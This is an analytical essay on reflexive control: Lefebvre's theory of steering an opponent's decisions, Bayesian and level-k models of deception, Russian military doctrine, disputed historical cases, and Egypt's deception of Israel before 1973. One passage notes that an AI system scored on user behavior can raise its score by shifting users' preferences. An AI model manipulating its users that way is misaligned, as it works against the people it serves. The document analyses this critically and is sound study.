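# AI-Enabled Reflexive Control and the Steering of Adversary Behavior

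## What it means to control an opponent's decision

Reflexive control is a method of steering an opponent by supplying the reasons for the opponent's decision. For example, a basketball player who wants to pass to the right turns his head to the left before passing. The defender sees this and moves left, which opens the lane on the right. The defender chose to move without being physically forced, but the passer gave him his reason for doing so.

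Reflexive control means conveying selected information or stimuli to an opponent so that the opponent voluntarily makes a decision that the sender chose in advance. The sender is called the controller, and the opponent is called the target. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, gives the basketball feint as a classic example. The Soviet researcher Vladimir Lefebvre developed the method into a theory in the 1960s. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, quotes the theory's founders as saying that control is achieved "not by blatant force" but by providing grounds from which the opponent derives the decision himself.

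The feint fits this definition somewhat loosely. *How does practice modulate fake-production costs in a basketball task?* reports that a head fake makes opponents respond more slowly and with more errors. Part of this effect is perceptual, because the turned head makes the direction of the pass harder to recognize. A general who moves three divisions after a week of reading intercepted messages is a clearer case, because he has time to weigh the evidence and does so as the controller hoped.

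Whether AI makes such steering easier, and whether easier steering makes a conflict more likely to escalate, depends on how well the controller can predict the target and what the target believes about the controller.

### Deception, threats, persuasion and conditioning

The closest American concept is military deception. The US military doctrine manual *Military Deception* (Joint Publication 3-13.4, 2012) defines it as deliberately misleading enemy decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help one's own mission. Reflexive control also aims to shape the enemy's decisions and not just his beliefs, but it can work without deceiving him. For example, one method that Thomas takes from the Russian general M. D. Ionov is to leave a road open so that an encircled enemy can withdraw. An enemy who takes the road does what the encircling commander wanted without believing anything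 false about the road. The example is borderline, however, because Ionov himself listed it among measures that present false information.

Some deception falls outside reflexive control. The Federation of American Scientists, in *military deception*, describes a US Army manual that distinguishes deception meant to increase an adversary's uncertainty from deception meant to reduce it and so encourage a mistaken decision. Contradictory reports that confuse a headquarters are reflexive control only if the controller wanted the headquarters to decide to delay.

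Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from acting, and compellence uses a threat to make an opponent act. Both must be open, because a threat cannot work unless the opponent knows the demand and what will follow a refusal. A threat changes the consequences of the opponent's choice, whereas reflexive control leaves the consequences alone and changes what the opponent sees. Russian authors do not keep to this distinction. Ionov's list of methods includes ultimatums and threats of sanctions, and a similar list by Colonel S. A. Komov includes deterrence by name. If all of that counts, almost any coercion is reflexive control and the term loses its use. A better borderline case is another of Ionov's methods, delegating powers to an irresponsible person so that the opponent fears the risk. The demand is public, which makes it a threat. The controller arranges the appointment as evidence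 to make the opponent believe the threat, and that part is reflexive control.

In ordinary persuasion, the speaker openly says what he wants and gives reasons, and the listener may well share his interest. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example on the border between persuasion and control. A judge and a prosecutor both start from a 30 percent probability that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, but he must report its result honestly. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. He does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. A result of "guilty" then raises the judge's estimate to exactly 50 percent, so she convicts in 60 percent of all cases,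 even though she knows how he designed the investigation and why.

The prosecutor picks the decision he wants beforehand and selects information to bring it about, while the judge decides freely. This fits reflexive control except that the prosecutor's aim is not secret. Thomas writes that the controller keeps the desired decision strictly secret, which would make the prosecutor a persuader rather than a controller. He still counts as a controller under the shorter definition, which does not require secrecy. Under either definition, the judge's full knowledge of the attempt does not protect her. This result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or conceal what the investigation finds, and a general at war faces no such restriction.

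Conditioning repeats a stimulus until the target responds to it in a fixed and predictable way, or stops responding. It works through habit, whereas reflexive control gives the target something to reason from. The two can overlap when a controller builds a habit in order to exploit it. *Fast Reflexion* describes Soviet laboratory games, mostly from the late 1960s, in which a computer program played the opponent. The program first taught people a way of playing that worked, then changed its tactics so that the same play worked against them. People switched abruptly, whereas a habit would be expected to fade gradually. Most likely, they had been acting on a picture of the opponent and discarded it when it failed, so the training had given them a reason as well as a habit. If so, a controller who relies on a trained response may not be able to use it often.

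An AI system scored on what its users do can raise its score by changing their behavior or preferences. This change is called an induced shift. It can happen without any sender having chosen the users' decision in advance, in which case it is not reflexive control in the strict sense.

### What the controller has to know

Every controller works from an opponent model, a description, in a person's head or in software, that predicts what the target will do when given a certain input. The passer's model is simply that defenders follow the head. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018) formalize this idea in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*. Let θ₁ stand for what side 1 believes about some unknown fact, θ₁₂ for what side 1 thinks side 2 believes about it, and θ₁₂₁ for what side 1 thinks side 2 thinks side 1 believes. They call the "side 2" in these expressions a phantom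 agent because it exists only in the mind of side 1. Side 1 chooses its action by working out what the phantom would do. A controller always does the same, so the steering goes wrong where the phantom and the real opponent differ.

Much of an opponent model describes the target's filter, meaning the concepts, experience, habits and machines the target uses to sort true and useful information from the rest. Thomas considers the chief task of reflexive control to be finding and exploiting the filter's weak link. A staff that trusts intercepted radio messages more than prisoners' statements has such a link, as does a program that classifies any large warm object as a tank.

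A side's degree of reflection is the number of levels of "what the other side thinks I will do" that it takes into account. A side that ignores its opponent's reasoning has degree zero. A side that models its opponent but assumes the opponent is not modeling it has degree one. A side that accounts for an opponent's degree-one reasoning has degree two. Thomas reports the view that the side with the higher degree is more likely to win.

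The winner is the side that correctly judges how far its opponent will reason, which is not always the side that reasons furthest. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) illustrates this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao must flee by one of two roads. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the worse one, the Huarong Road, and lights campfires there. The fires truthfully signal where the ambush is, but Cao Cao expects a lie, so he takes the Huarong Road and runs into Kongming. Crawford describes this as level-k reasoning, in which each level is the best reply to the level below it, starting from someone who tells the truth or believes what he hears. Cao Cao reasons at level two and Kongming at level three. If Kongming had gone two levels further and expected Cao Cao to take the fires at face value, he would have lit them on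 the empty road, and Cao Cao would have ridden past them to safety.

In closed-loop steering, the controller can improve its guess by observing each response and adjusting the next input. Open-loop steering follows a fixed plan. A deception staff that broadcasts false messages on a timetable is using open-loop steering. If it checks each night whether enemy units have moved and rewrites the next day's messages accordingly, it is using closed-loop steering. Chotikul reports that Soviet experimenters found reflexive control can work without feedback. Feedback helps the controller measure the effect and correct mistakes, but the controller can do without it where it is hard to organize or too expensive.

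### The calculation

The formal core is short. The target cannot see the true state of the world. It sees an observation, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the best expected payoff:

best action given s = the action a with the largest sum, over all states w, of P(w given s) × payoff(a, w)

The controller chooses s, the observation. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model works this way, and its sender cannot pay the receiver or change her payoffs, a restriction that formally separates steering from threatening. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that US Marine Corps planners follow the same chain less formally, asking what the adversary should see and what it should think when it sees it.

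Take a target that expects an attack either in the north or in the south and can defend only one of them. It gains 1 for defending the right place and 0 for the wrong one, so it defends the north if the probability of a northern attack exceeds 0.5. At the outset it puts that probability at 0.4. Then it hears heavy radio traffic in the north. The traffic is a warning indicator, an observable sign that is more likely when an attack is coming than when it is not. Before a northern attack such traffic has probability 0.9. Before a southern attack, the target believes, it has probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives:

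P(north given traffic) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

The target defends the north, so a controller who plans to attack in the south needs only a few transmitters in the north. The target will then make a decision that is reasonable by its own standards but leaves the south open.

If the target instead assumes that the controller would fake the traffic before any southern attack, both probabilities are 0.9 and the result is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4, the same as the target's initial estimate. The target therefore stays in the south. The trick fails because the target's model of the controller has changed, even though the transmitters and messages are the same.

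A target can also be too suspicious. One that has read about deception might decide that a real northern attack would come under radio silence, with traffic at only 0.2, and that traffic indicates a feint.

| Traffic before a northern attack, as the target believes | Traffic before a southern attack, as the target believes | Estimate for the north after traffic | Estimate for the north after silence |
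|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The bottom row is a numerical example of Cao Cao's mistake. The controller can steer the target again, now by keeping quiet, which sends the target north.

Most targets are unsure whether they face a bluffer. Suppose the target assigns probability b to facing a controller who fakes the traffic at a rate of 0.9, and otherwise expects the old rate of 0.3. The chance of traffic before a southern attack is then 0.3 + 0.6b. The trick works if this is below 0.6, so b must be below one half. A target can therefore be quite suspicious and still go north. But each trick it later discovers raises b, so the method becomes less effective with repeated use.

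### When both sides know the game

Deceptive messages can steer an opponent in practice, although a fully rational target should be immune if steering depends on the target's model of the controller. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains why theory predicts this immunity when the two sides' interests are directly opposed and sending a message does not itself affect their payoffs. Any message that informed the receiver would hurt the sender, so in equilibrium (where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's) the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. The paper accounts for successful deception by adding players who reason only a few levels deep. Where they are common, a rational sender picks the message that fools the most frequent kind, and a rational receiver, who cannot tell which kind of sender he faces, may sometimes be fooled as well.

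The other explanation is that feints use up resources. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides resources between a real objective and a false one, while the defender sees only a noisy signal of the division. The defender cannot ignore the signal, because the attacker would then stop wasting resources on feints and the signal would become reliable. When the signal is very revealing, making a large feint every time fails, because the defender learns to guard the other place. The attacker then does best to feint unpredictably, putting more than half of the resources into the false objective whenever he feints.

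Their main historical case is Operation Fortitude, the Allied effort in 1944 to keep German forces at Calais while the invasion went to Normandy. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton, with inflatable tanks and large volumes of coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, and they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions were still at Calais after the landings. Crawford, who uses the same case, admits that the history was much more complex, and the presence of those divisions does not by itself prove that the radio traffic kept them there.

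*Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* notes that athletes expect opponents to deceive them. This may make them more sceptical than people in conversation, but fakes still often work. *Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball* cites a finding that 73 percent of shot fakes succeed in the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Defenders can't ignore every raised ball, because they would then leave real shots uncontested.

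A controller may not need the target to believe something false. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender protects a real asset beside a decoy. The attacker reasons perfectly and knows the defender's strategy, but has to infer which asset is real from where the defender puts resources. In the paper's worked case, the defender puts resources on the decoy with probability 0.29. This holds the attacker's belief at 53 to 47, where the attacker has no reason to prefer one move to another, and that serves the defender best.

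### Crisis stability

A target that guards the wrong sector may lose a battle, but in a crisis between armed states it may also have the option of attacking first. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to strike. It weakens when warning indicators, real or planted, convince one side that an attack is coming and that waiting for it would be worse than starting the war.

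## The Soviet and Russian theory of reflexive control

In the 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, worked at the First Computer Center of the Soviet Ministry of Defense in Moscow. King (2017) writes in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars* that Lefebvre first wanted to improve the Soviet side's own decisions, using ideas from game theory and cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems. The Soviet authorities had at first rejected cybernetics as a pseudoscience that contradicted Marxism. Chotikul dates its acceptance to 1956, when the need for better technology and fewer costly errors outweighed the objection. She suspects that Soviet interest was partly due to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called cybernetics and game theory the foundations of "the theory of How to Get Your Own Way".

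Standard game theory works out each side's best choice from the payoffs. Lefebvre added each side's picture of the other's reasoning. *В.А. Лефевру — 80* (2016), a Russian tribute for his eightieth birthday, places this work in the mid-1960s and credits him with the terms "reflexive system" and "reflexive control". "Reflexive" here refers to reflection, one mind mirroring another, not to a reflex such as a knee jerk.

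Lefebvre and G. L. Smolyan set out the theory in *Algebra of Conflict* (1968). According to King, Lefebvre divides an opponent's decision-making into four parts: his perception of the situation, his goals, his doctrine (the procedure he uses to turn these into a plan) and his decision. A controller can change the opponent's perception by faking strength in one sector, give him a new goal by threatening a town he will feel obliged to save, or teach him a false rule for reading the controller's moves. Chotikul reports that perception and goals are the easiest to influence and that doctrine is harder. Lefebvre and Smolyan conceded, as King notes, that a commander in the field may never fully understand how his enemy decides.

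### Pictures of pictures

Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, start from the observation that people have an image of reality in their minds and that the image never quite matches. Lefebvre's notation keeps track of such images, including images of other people's images. The basic expression in Chotikul's account is:

Ω = T + Qx + Py

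T is the situation itself, Q is everything side X has in mind, and P is everything side Y has in mind. A small letter after a term shows whose mind it is in, so Tx is X's picture of the situation and Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture. The θ notation of Novikov and his colleagues uses the opposite order, with the first index naming the person doing the thinking. The plus sign lists the pictures that exist and does not mean numerical addition.

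Suppose that X plans to attack in the south and Y has to guess where the attack will come. X knows the situation and also has an idea of what Y believes, so Q = T + Ty. Y has only a picture of the situation, so P = T. Putting these into the expression gives:

Ω = T + (T + Ty)x + Ty = T + Tx + Tyx + Ty

The four terms are the coming southern attack, X's knowledge of it, X's idea of what Y believes, and what Y actually believes. The first operation on Chotikul's list is the transfer of false information about the situation, which turns Tyx into Ty. X starts with the picture it wants Y to have, an attack in the north, and sends radio traffic until Y believes it. If Y discovers the plan, a fifth term appears, Tyxy, which is Y's picture of what X wants Y to believe. Y can then ignore the traffic, or pretend to believe it and prepare an ambush in the south.

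The notation helps a planner check that he has not confused what the enemy believes with what he hopes the enemy believes. However, it does not give the probability that the radio traffic will convince Y, which is what a commander most needs to know. Lefebvre's later algebra deals with a different problem, that of working out each group member's choice from the members' influence on one another. In *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (2011), which uses this algebra, the letters stand for people, and (a + b)c describes a group in which a and b are in conflict with each other but both are allied with c.

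### From algebra to a list of methods

Military authors took up the idea within a few years. Thomas (2019), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory*, quotes K. V. Tarakanov's 1974 definition, which closely follows Lefebvre's. Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff also took an interest. He and D. S. Kontorov named four main types of reflexive control: camouflage, disinformation, demonstrations of readiness, and stimulation (information that causes the enemy to act in a predetermined way). Lefebvre left for the United States in 1974 and continued his career at the University of California, Irvine.

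Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s. No Soviet military encyclopedia contained the term "reflexive control", so the concept did not officially exist, and he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. A 1995 article by Ionov, which Thomas summarizes in detail, sorts the available measures into four methods.

The first is pressure, which a side can apply by raising the alert level of its forces, testing a weapon or carrying out a limited strike. Ionov also includes showing mercy to an ally of the enemy that has stopped fighting, presumably because it gives the remaining allies a reason to stop too.

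The second method is to give the enemy false information about the situation. An army can conceal its strength, build mock installations where it is weak, or deliberately lose documents that it wants the enemy to read.

Ionov's third method targets the enemy's decision-making process. A government might publish a distorted doctrine so that foreign officers who study it expect the wrong moves, or repeatedly rehearse what looks like a routine plan. Ionov also includes strikes on headquarters and key figures, although killing a commander can't produce the decision the controller wanted from him. Chotikul's sources account for such strikes by distinguishing "destructive" reflexive control, which paralyzes the enemy's decision-making, from the "constructive" kind, which leads him to a chosen decision.

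Finally, a controller can change how much time the enemy has to decide. The simplest way is to start fighting unexpectedly. Another is to give the enemy information about an earlier conflict that resembles the present one. The enemy thinks he recognizes the situation, stops looking for differences and decides too quickly.

Ionov considered reflexive control risky. The enemy may discover the attempt and begin his own, and better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely. A coalition is harder to steer than a single state because its members think differently and the relations between them change. He thought success was more likely when the controller already knows the enemy's original plan. He also recommended harsh forms of pressure, and Thomas's examples include deliberate cruelty toward civilians and prisoners of war. Such pressure has little in common with Lefebvre's idea, since terror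 does not depend on leading the victim through a chain of reasoning.

Colonel S. A. Komov published a longer list in 1997 and renamed the subject "intellectual" methods of information warfare. Most of his entries repeat Ionov's, and one of them, overload, appears twice. Exhaustion and pacification are more interesting. Exhaustion means getting the enemy to waste resources on useless operations before the real fight. Ionov had mentioned provoking retaliation that would use up the enemy's resources, but Komov makes that the purpose. Pacification means convincing the enemy that preparations for an attack are a planned exercise, which lowers his vigilance. The controller wants the target to do nothing, and success is hard to prove afterward because a government that did not mobilize may have had several reasons not to.

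### Finding the weak point of the filter

All of these methods depend on knowing the particular target. A fake headquarters has no effect on an enemy who never intercepts its messages. Colonel S. Leonenko, who also wrote in the 1990s, therefore focused mainly on the filter a target uses to sort information. According to Thomas, the filter also includes the enemy's favorite combat techniques and a psychological portrait of the enemy.

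The controller has to find out what reports the target receives, which of them he trusts and how he usually responds. The weak point is where the target would act on a false report without checking it. It may be technical, such as a radio intercept service with a good reputation and no second source. It may also be personal. For example, an intelligence officer whose superiors blamed him for missing the last attack is likely to pass on doubtful warnings of the next one. Leonenko mentions biographical data, habits and psychological weaknesses as material. Ionov adds that some weaknesses are nearly universal, such as fear of danger and unwillingness to do someone else's work, while others come with a person's role.

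Reflexive control is a lot of work for an ordinary staff. In a 2015 article in the Russian *Journal of the Academy of Military Science*, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiriushin proposed a separate force for it, with its own personnel and equipment. The force would study how opponents decide, recommend measures to the commander, and send "information packets" that either hide the real situation or describe one that does not exist.

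When Leonenko wrote in 1995, computers were already doing part of the filter's work, and he thought this could either hinder or help the controller. A computer processes data quickly and accurately, so a staff that uses one can more easily recognize an attempt to steer it. But a computer lacks human intuition, which may improve the controller's chances. He was especially concerned about reconnaissance equipment and weapon guidance systems, which do not detect the things a person would react to. He concluded that a controller now had to act against machines as well as people.

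Leonenko argued this from general principles, not experiments. Both parts of the argument can be true because they apply to different tasks. A computer that compares thousands of reports may detect that a supposed tank division has ordered no fuel, while a guidance system that looks for a single heat pattern has nothing to compare it with. Thomas's example of the second problem is the Kosovo war, in which Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at fake targets. The decoys worked, but people also looked at the images and approved the strikes, so the example cannot show that the machines were easier to fool than their operators. Leonenko also assumed that intuition protects people, but it did not protect Cao Cao, who took the road with the campfires because he felt sure they were a trick.

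Russian-language authors have continued to write about computers and AI in connection with reflexive control. Tikhanychev's *Battlefield informatization* looks at ways of controlling an enemy by deliberately distorting information about one's own troops, goals and conditions. *Modeling reflection in artificial intelligence systems* (Listopad, Matsoula and Luchko, 2024) reviews efforts to give AI systems a capacity for reflection. *«Smart polemos»* (Fedorchenko, 2025) discusses AI in information wars ("polemos" is Greek for war), and *Анализ тенденций влияния искусственного интеллекта на геополитику и безопасность* (Маслобоев and Цыгичко, 2025) treats AI as a source of new threats to geopolitics and security. V. N. Tsygichko (Цыгичко) also co-wrote a 1995 newspaper article on information weapons, which argued that false or distorted information can reflexively control an enemy.

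*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese academic debates about whether AI is changing the prevailing idea of how states fight. Academic writing about AI in information war does not show that any Russian headquarters uses AI to steer an opponent's decisions.

### Three claimed successes

Thomas and King illustrate the theory with historical cases. Showing that reflexive control worked requires knowing which decision the controller wanted and what he conveyed to get it. It also requires some reason to think that the target would otherwise have decided differently, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

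During the Cold War, the Soviet Union drove fake intercontinental missiles through Moscow in military parades, which foreign attachés regularly attended because they were one of the few legal opportunities to look at Soviet weapons. Thomas, whose source is a 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovskii Komsomolets*, writes that the designers made the warheads look huge and suggested that each missile carried several. The Soviet authorities also prepared false supporting evidence for Western intelligence services to find. The aim, in his account, was to make foreign scientists waste time trying to copy technology that did not exist. King, citing a 1998 report in *The Independent*, adds that the GR-1 missile appeared on Red Square as a dummy in 1965, a year after the Soviet Union had abandoned the project.

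Two newspapers therefore give some support to the claim that the missiles were fake. But neither Thomas nor King names a Western laboratory that pursued the dead-end research, or a government decision that the missiles changed. King does say that the parades gave the West a false impression of Soviet technology. Even if they did, reflexive control also requires that the impression lead the adversary to act as intended.

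The siege of the Russian parliament in October 1993 comes closer, because the account includes a decision. Opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building and would not come out even to address their supporters. According to Thomas, the security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post during a large rally. The services then broadcast, on an inactive frequency, a staged conversation between two senior Interior Ministry officers about an imminent assault on the building. One officer kept repeating an order to get "the Chechen", and to kill him if necessary. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of the parliament, was a Chechen. Within minutes he and the former vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, appeared on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

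If the story is accurate, the staged message reached the right people and they made a decision almost at once. But Thomas heard it from one Interior Ministry lieutenant, in Moscow in 1994, and writes only that the military "reputedly" did this. The two leaders may also have sent the crowd to the television station without hearing any broadcast, because it had just overrun a police post and seemed able to take the station too. The result also differs from the purpose Thomas describes. He says the plan was meant to get the occupiers and their supporters out of the building, but it led to an attack on a television station elsewhere in the city. Perhaps the planners wanted exactly that, but it is easy to call an outcome predetermined after it has happened.

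Russia is the target in the third case. In 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. Thomas reports that some Russians consider it a classic American use of reflexive control. In their view, the United States got the Soviet Union to spend money on matching a system that existed mostly as promises, until the effort exhausted the Soviet economy. This would be an example of what Komov calls exhaustion, applied to a whole country. Major General N. I. Turko, who taught at the General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons did more than any other weapon to defeat the Soviet Union.

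King repeats the claim and says the program drew Soviet resources away from more attainable projects. But neither he nor Thomas cites a sum of money, a Soviet spending decision or an American document that states such an aim. An American government that only wanted a missile defense would have announced the same program. Soviet planners also had an ordinary reason to respond, because a working defense would have weakened their deterrent.

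The Russian interpretation is better evidence of how Russian theorists think. Some look so hard for reflexive control that they will find it in almost any event that turns out badly. Thomas writes that some have wondered whether the concept of information warfare is another American attempt to make Russia spend money on technology beyond its reach. In 2005 the Russian author V. Kovalev wrote that even joint modeling of nuclear deterrence with the United States offered "excellent opportunities for reflexive control" over Russia.

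### Doctrine or label

Thomas treats reflexive control as a method that Russian military planners use, and he warns in his 2019 survey that ignoring it "invites being controlled by the Russians". Sceptics suspect that much of what is called reflexive control is ordinary deception, or not even deception. The official texts are consistent with both views.

In 2011 the Russian Defense Ministry published *Conceptual Views*, a document about what the armed forces do in "information space". Its definition of information war covers damage to information systems and mass psychological campaigns, and it ends with "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents". Thomas calls this a somewhat hidden definition of reflexive control and sees no difference between it and the theorists' versions. However, the definition does not use the term, and its wording would also cover a campaign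 of cyberattacks on power stations that continued until the government gave in. Lefebvre and Smolyan defined their method by contrast with that kind of force.

The term "reflexive control" appears in a dictionary that the journal *Military Thought* published in 2018, with entries from 2011 to 2014. One entry stays close to Lefebvre and refers to giving the enemy a "justification" for a decision. Another, from 2013, includes forcing the enemy to make irrational decisions. These ideas are nearly opposite, since Lefebvre's target reasons correctly from what he has received. A third entry extends the term to control over the entire course of a battle. Russian military authors clearly use the term, but they have not settled what it means.

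Some of this vagueness goes back to the founders. Chotikul quotes a passage that counts provocations, intrigues, disguises and deceit in general as achievements of reflexive control. The American analyst Clifford Reid, who worked only from Soviet sources, divided the subject into ten categories in 1987, and Thomas notes that the first seven are essentially deception. The other three go beyond what most people mean by deception: steering a fight between two opponents from outside, exploiting an opponent's own attempt at reflexive control, and controlling an opponent who relies on game theory. The last is plausible because anyone who knows the payoffs can often calculate what such an opponent will do. Yet none of the three claimed successes belongs clearly to any of these categories.

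Western analysts have stretched the label further. In 2012 supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails with supposed instructions for a rally against Putin, and the attached document installed software that overwrote their files. Thomas counts this as reflexive control because the recipients thought they were acting for themselves, a standard that would also cover every phishing email. He also presents an article by V. L. Makhnin as a comment on the conflict in Ukraine, although it appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, about a year before Russia seized Crimea. Makhnin describes breaking the will of an adversary's leaders by switching from cooperation to conflict, and Thomas connects this with truce talks between Putin and the Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko. Makhnin cannot have been writing about that war, though he may have described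 a method that Russia later used.

The Spanish article *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* seeks to separate reflexive control from misused expressions such as "hybrid war" and the "Gerasimov Doctrine", a supposed Russian master plan named after the chief of the General Staff, and to return it to its scientific tradition. It criticizes the literature but does not deny that the theory exists. *Control reflexivo* (Martínez Pontijas, 2020), another Spanish paper, argues that the concept is much more than disinformation and that social networks have given it new tools.

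Some scholarship also supports the view that reflexive control is a real doctrine. Yüksel (2023), in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, counts it among five fundamental concepts, based on their historical continuity and strategic relevance. The study traces the other four, which include forecasting and combat readiness, from 1856, but reflexive control first appears in the chapter on 1990 to 2010. For that chapter, Yüksel analyzed 43 articles from *Military Thought* that discuss or use the five concepts. Because the articles were selected for this reason, they can show how officers write about reflexive control but can't be used to estimate how many officers care about it.

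Russian researchers are still doing technical work on reflexive control. *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control*, by Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov of the Russian Air Force academy in Voronezh, presents a mathematical model that identifies when a side should begin reflexive control and which strategy is then best. It applies the model to the distribution of weapons among targets. Fedyanin's 2025 dissertation at the civilian Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, *Модели информационных процессов в рефлексивном управлении активными сетевыми структурами*, studies reflexive control in networks. Sixty years of modeling suggests that the concept has substance, but it does not show that military staffs are ordered to use it. Kazakov and Kiriushin's proposal for a special force suggests that in 2015 they did not think the army had what it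 needed.

Secrecy could explain why better evidence is missing. Chotikul reports that the Soviet authorities had classified the theory as top secret by the mid-1980s. Her source was Lefebvre, who was by then living in the United States and was anxious for Americans to take his subject seriously. He also told her that American society had a rank of reflection of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, but she mentions no measurement behind this. He knew the Soviet work from the inside but was hardly a neutral judge of its importance. The argument from secrecy can also be made to fit any published doctrine. Major-General A. F. Klimenko wrote in 1997 that Russia's published military doctrine itself has the property of reflexive control. If so, a doctrine might be a trick whether or not it mentioned the method.

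A more practical objection is that reflexive control may work only on people already inclined to do what the controller wants. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* accepts that Russia used reflexive control techniques in Ukraine, but argues that their main purpose was to persuade Western leaders to stay on the sidelines, which most of them wanted to do anyway. Leaders determined to stop Russia would not have fallen for them. On this view, Russia was skilled at noticing what leaders already wanted to do and giving them an excuse to do it, which is far less than control but may often be enough.

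Reflexive control is therefore best understood as a real theory whose role in practice is uncertain. Russian officers have a vocabulary for planning an opponent's decision, and some have thought carefully about how to do it. But the evidence discussed here does not include both a Russian plan specifying the decision Russia wanted from an opponent and records from the other side showing why the opponent made it. Without both, an analyst can usually establish that Russia tried to deceive an opponent, but not that it controlled what the opponent did next.

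## How Egypt dulled Israeli warning before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most of Israel's soldiers were at home. Unlike the Soviet cases, this one has a good account from the target's side, because Israel investigated its own mistake. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry set up that November, examined what Israeli intelligence had seen and why the army had waited.

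Since the 1967 war, Israel had held the Sinai peninsula as far as the Suez Canal, with the Egyptian army on the opposite bank. Reservists made up 80 percent of the Israeli army, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, so Israel could fight a major war only after calling them up. Its plans assumed about 48 hours of warning. Egypt therefore needed to get Israel to leave its reservists at home, a technique Komov later called pacification.

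### A belief that had been true

Israeli military intelligence relied on an assumption known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission defined it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Brookings traces much of this belief to Ashraf Marwan, a spy and the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range fighter-bombers to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv.

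Many of Egypt's generals did think this way. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Gawrych, 1996) describes a January 1972 meeting at which the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that a limited war would gain nothing and that the air force could not yet challenge Israel's. Sadat dismissed him that October. The new plan was to cross the canal, hold a strip about ten to fifteen kilometers deep protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to restart diplomacy. This plan did not require bombers that could reach Tel Aviv, so Israel's opponent model no longer matched Sadat's policy.

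By some measures Egypt had even met the old conditions. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April 1973 and gave it a means of striking Israel's interior. Gawrych adds that the Soviet Union delivered a few Scuds in mid-September, though Marwan's last report before the war, held by the Israel State Archives, described the new missiles as not yet operational. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* reports that Israeli military intelligence still rated the likelihood of war as "low" 24 hours before the attack, because its senior analysts believed Egypt was waiting for the weapons.

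### Alarms without a war

Sadat had threatened war repeatedly since 1971, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* describes how Israeli intelligence came to regard him as crying wolf. During another alarm in December 1972, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, called a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack "a low probability, but it is a possibility", as recorded in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*.

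The Egyptian army had also held spring and autumn exercises since 1968. The last was called Tahrir 41 (*tahrir* means "liberation"), but the number does not show how many earlier exercises brought large forces to the canal.

In April and May 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack around the middle of May, and saw artillery and bridging equipment gathering near the canal. The Israeli research institute INSS recounts that Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, told the government on 24 April that Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. The army still set up a new armored division and moved emergency stores closer to the front, but no attack came. Gawrych writes that the government had also mobilized some reservists "at great cost to the treasury", but he gives no sum.

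Historians disagree about what happened in the spring of 1973. In the usual version, Egypt and Syria were about to attack and Israel's measures deterred them. If so, the warning was correct and looked false only because Israel acted on it. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects this version based on minutes from government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israeli leaders did not consider war imminent, and that the army called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If that is right, part of what became known as an expensive false alarm was a call-up for the parade. The minutes deserve more trust than the later memories of officers with reputations to defend, and they also show that the government ordered the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer.

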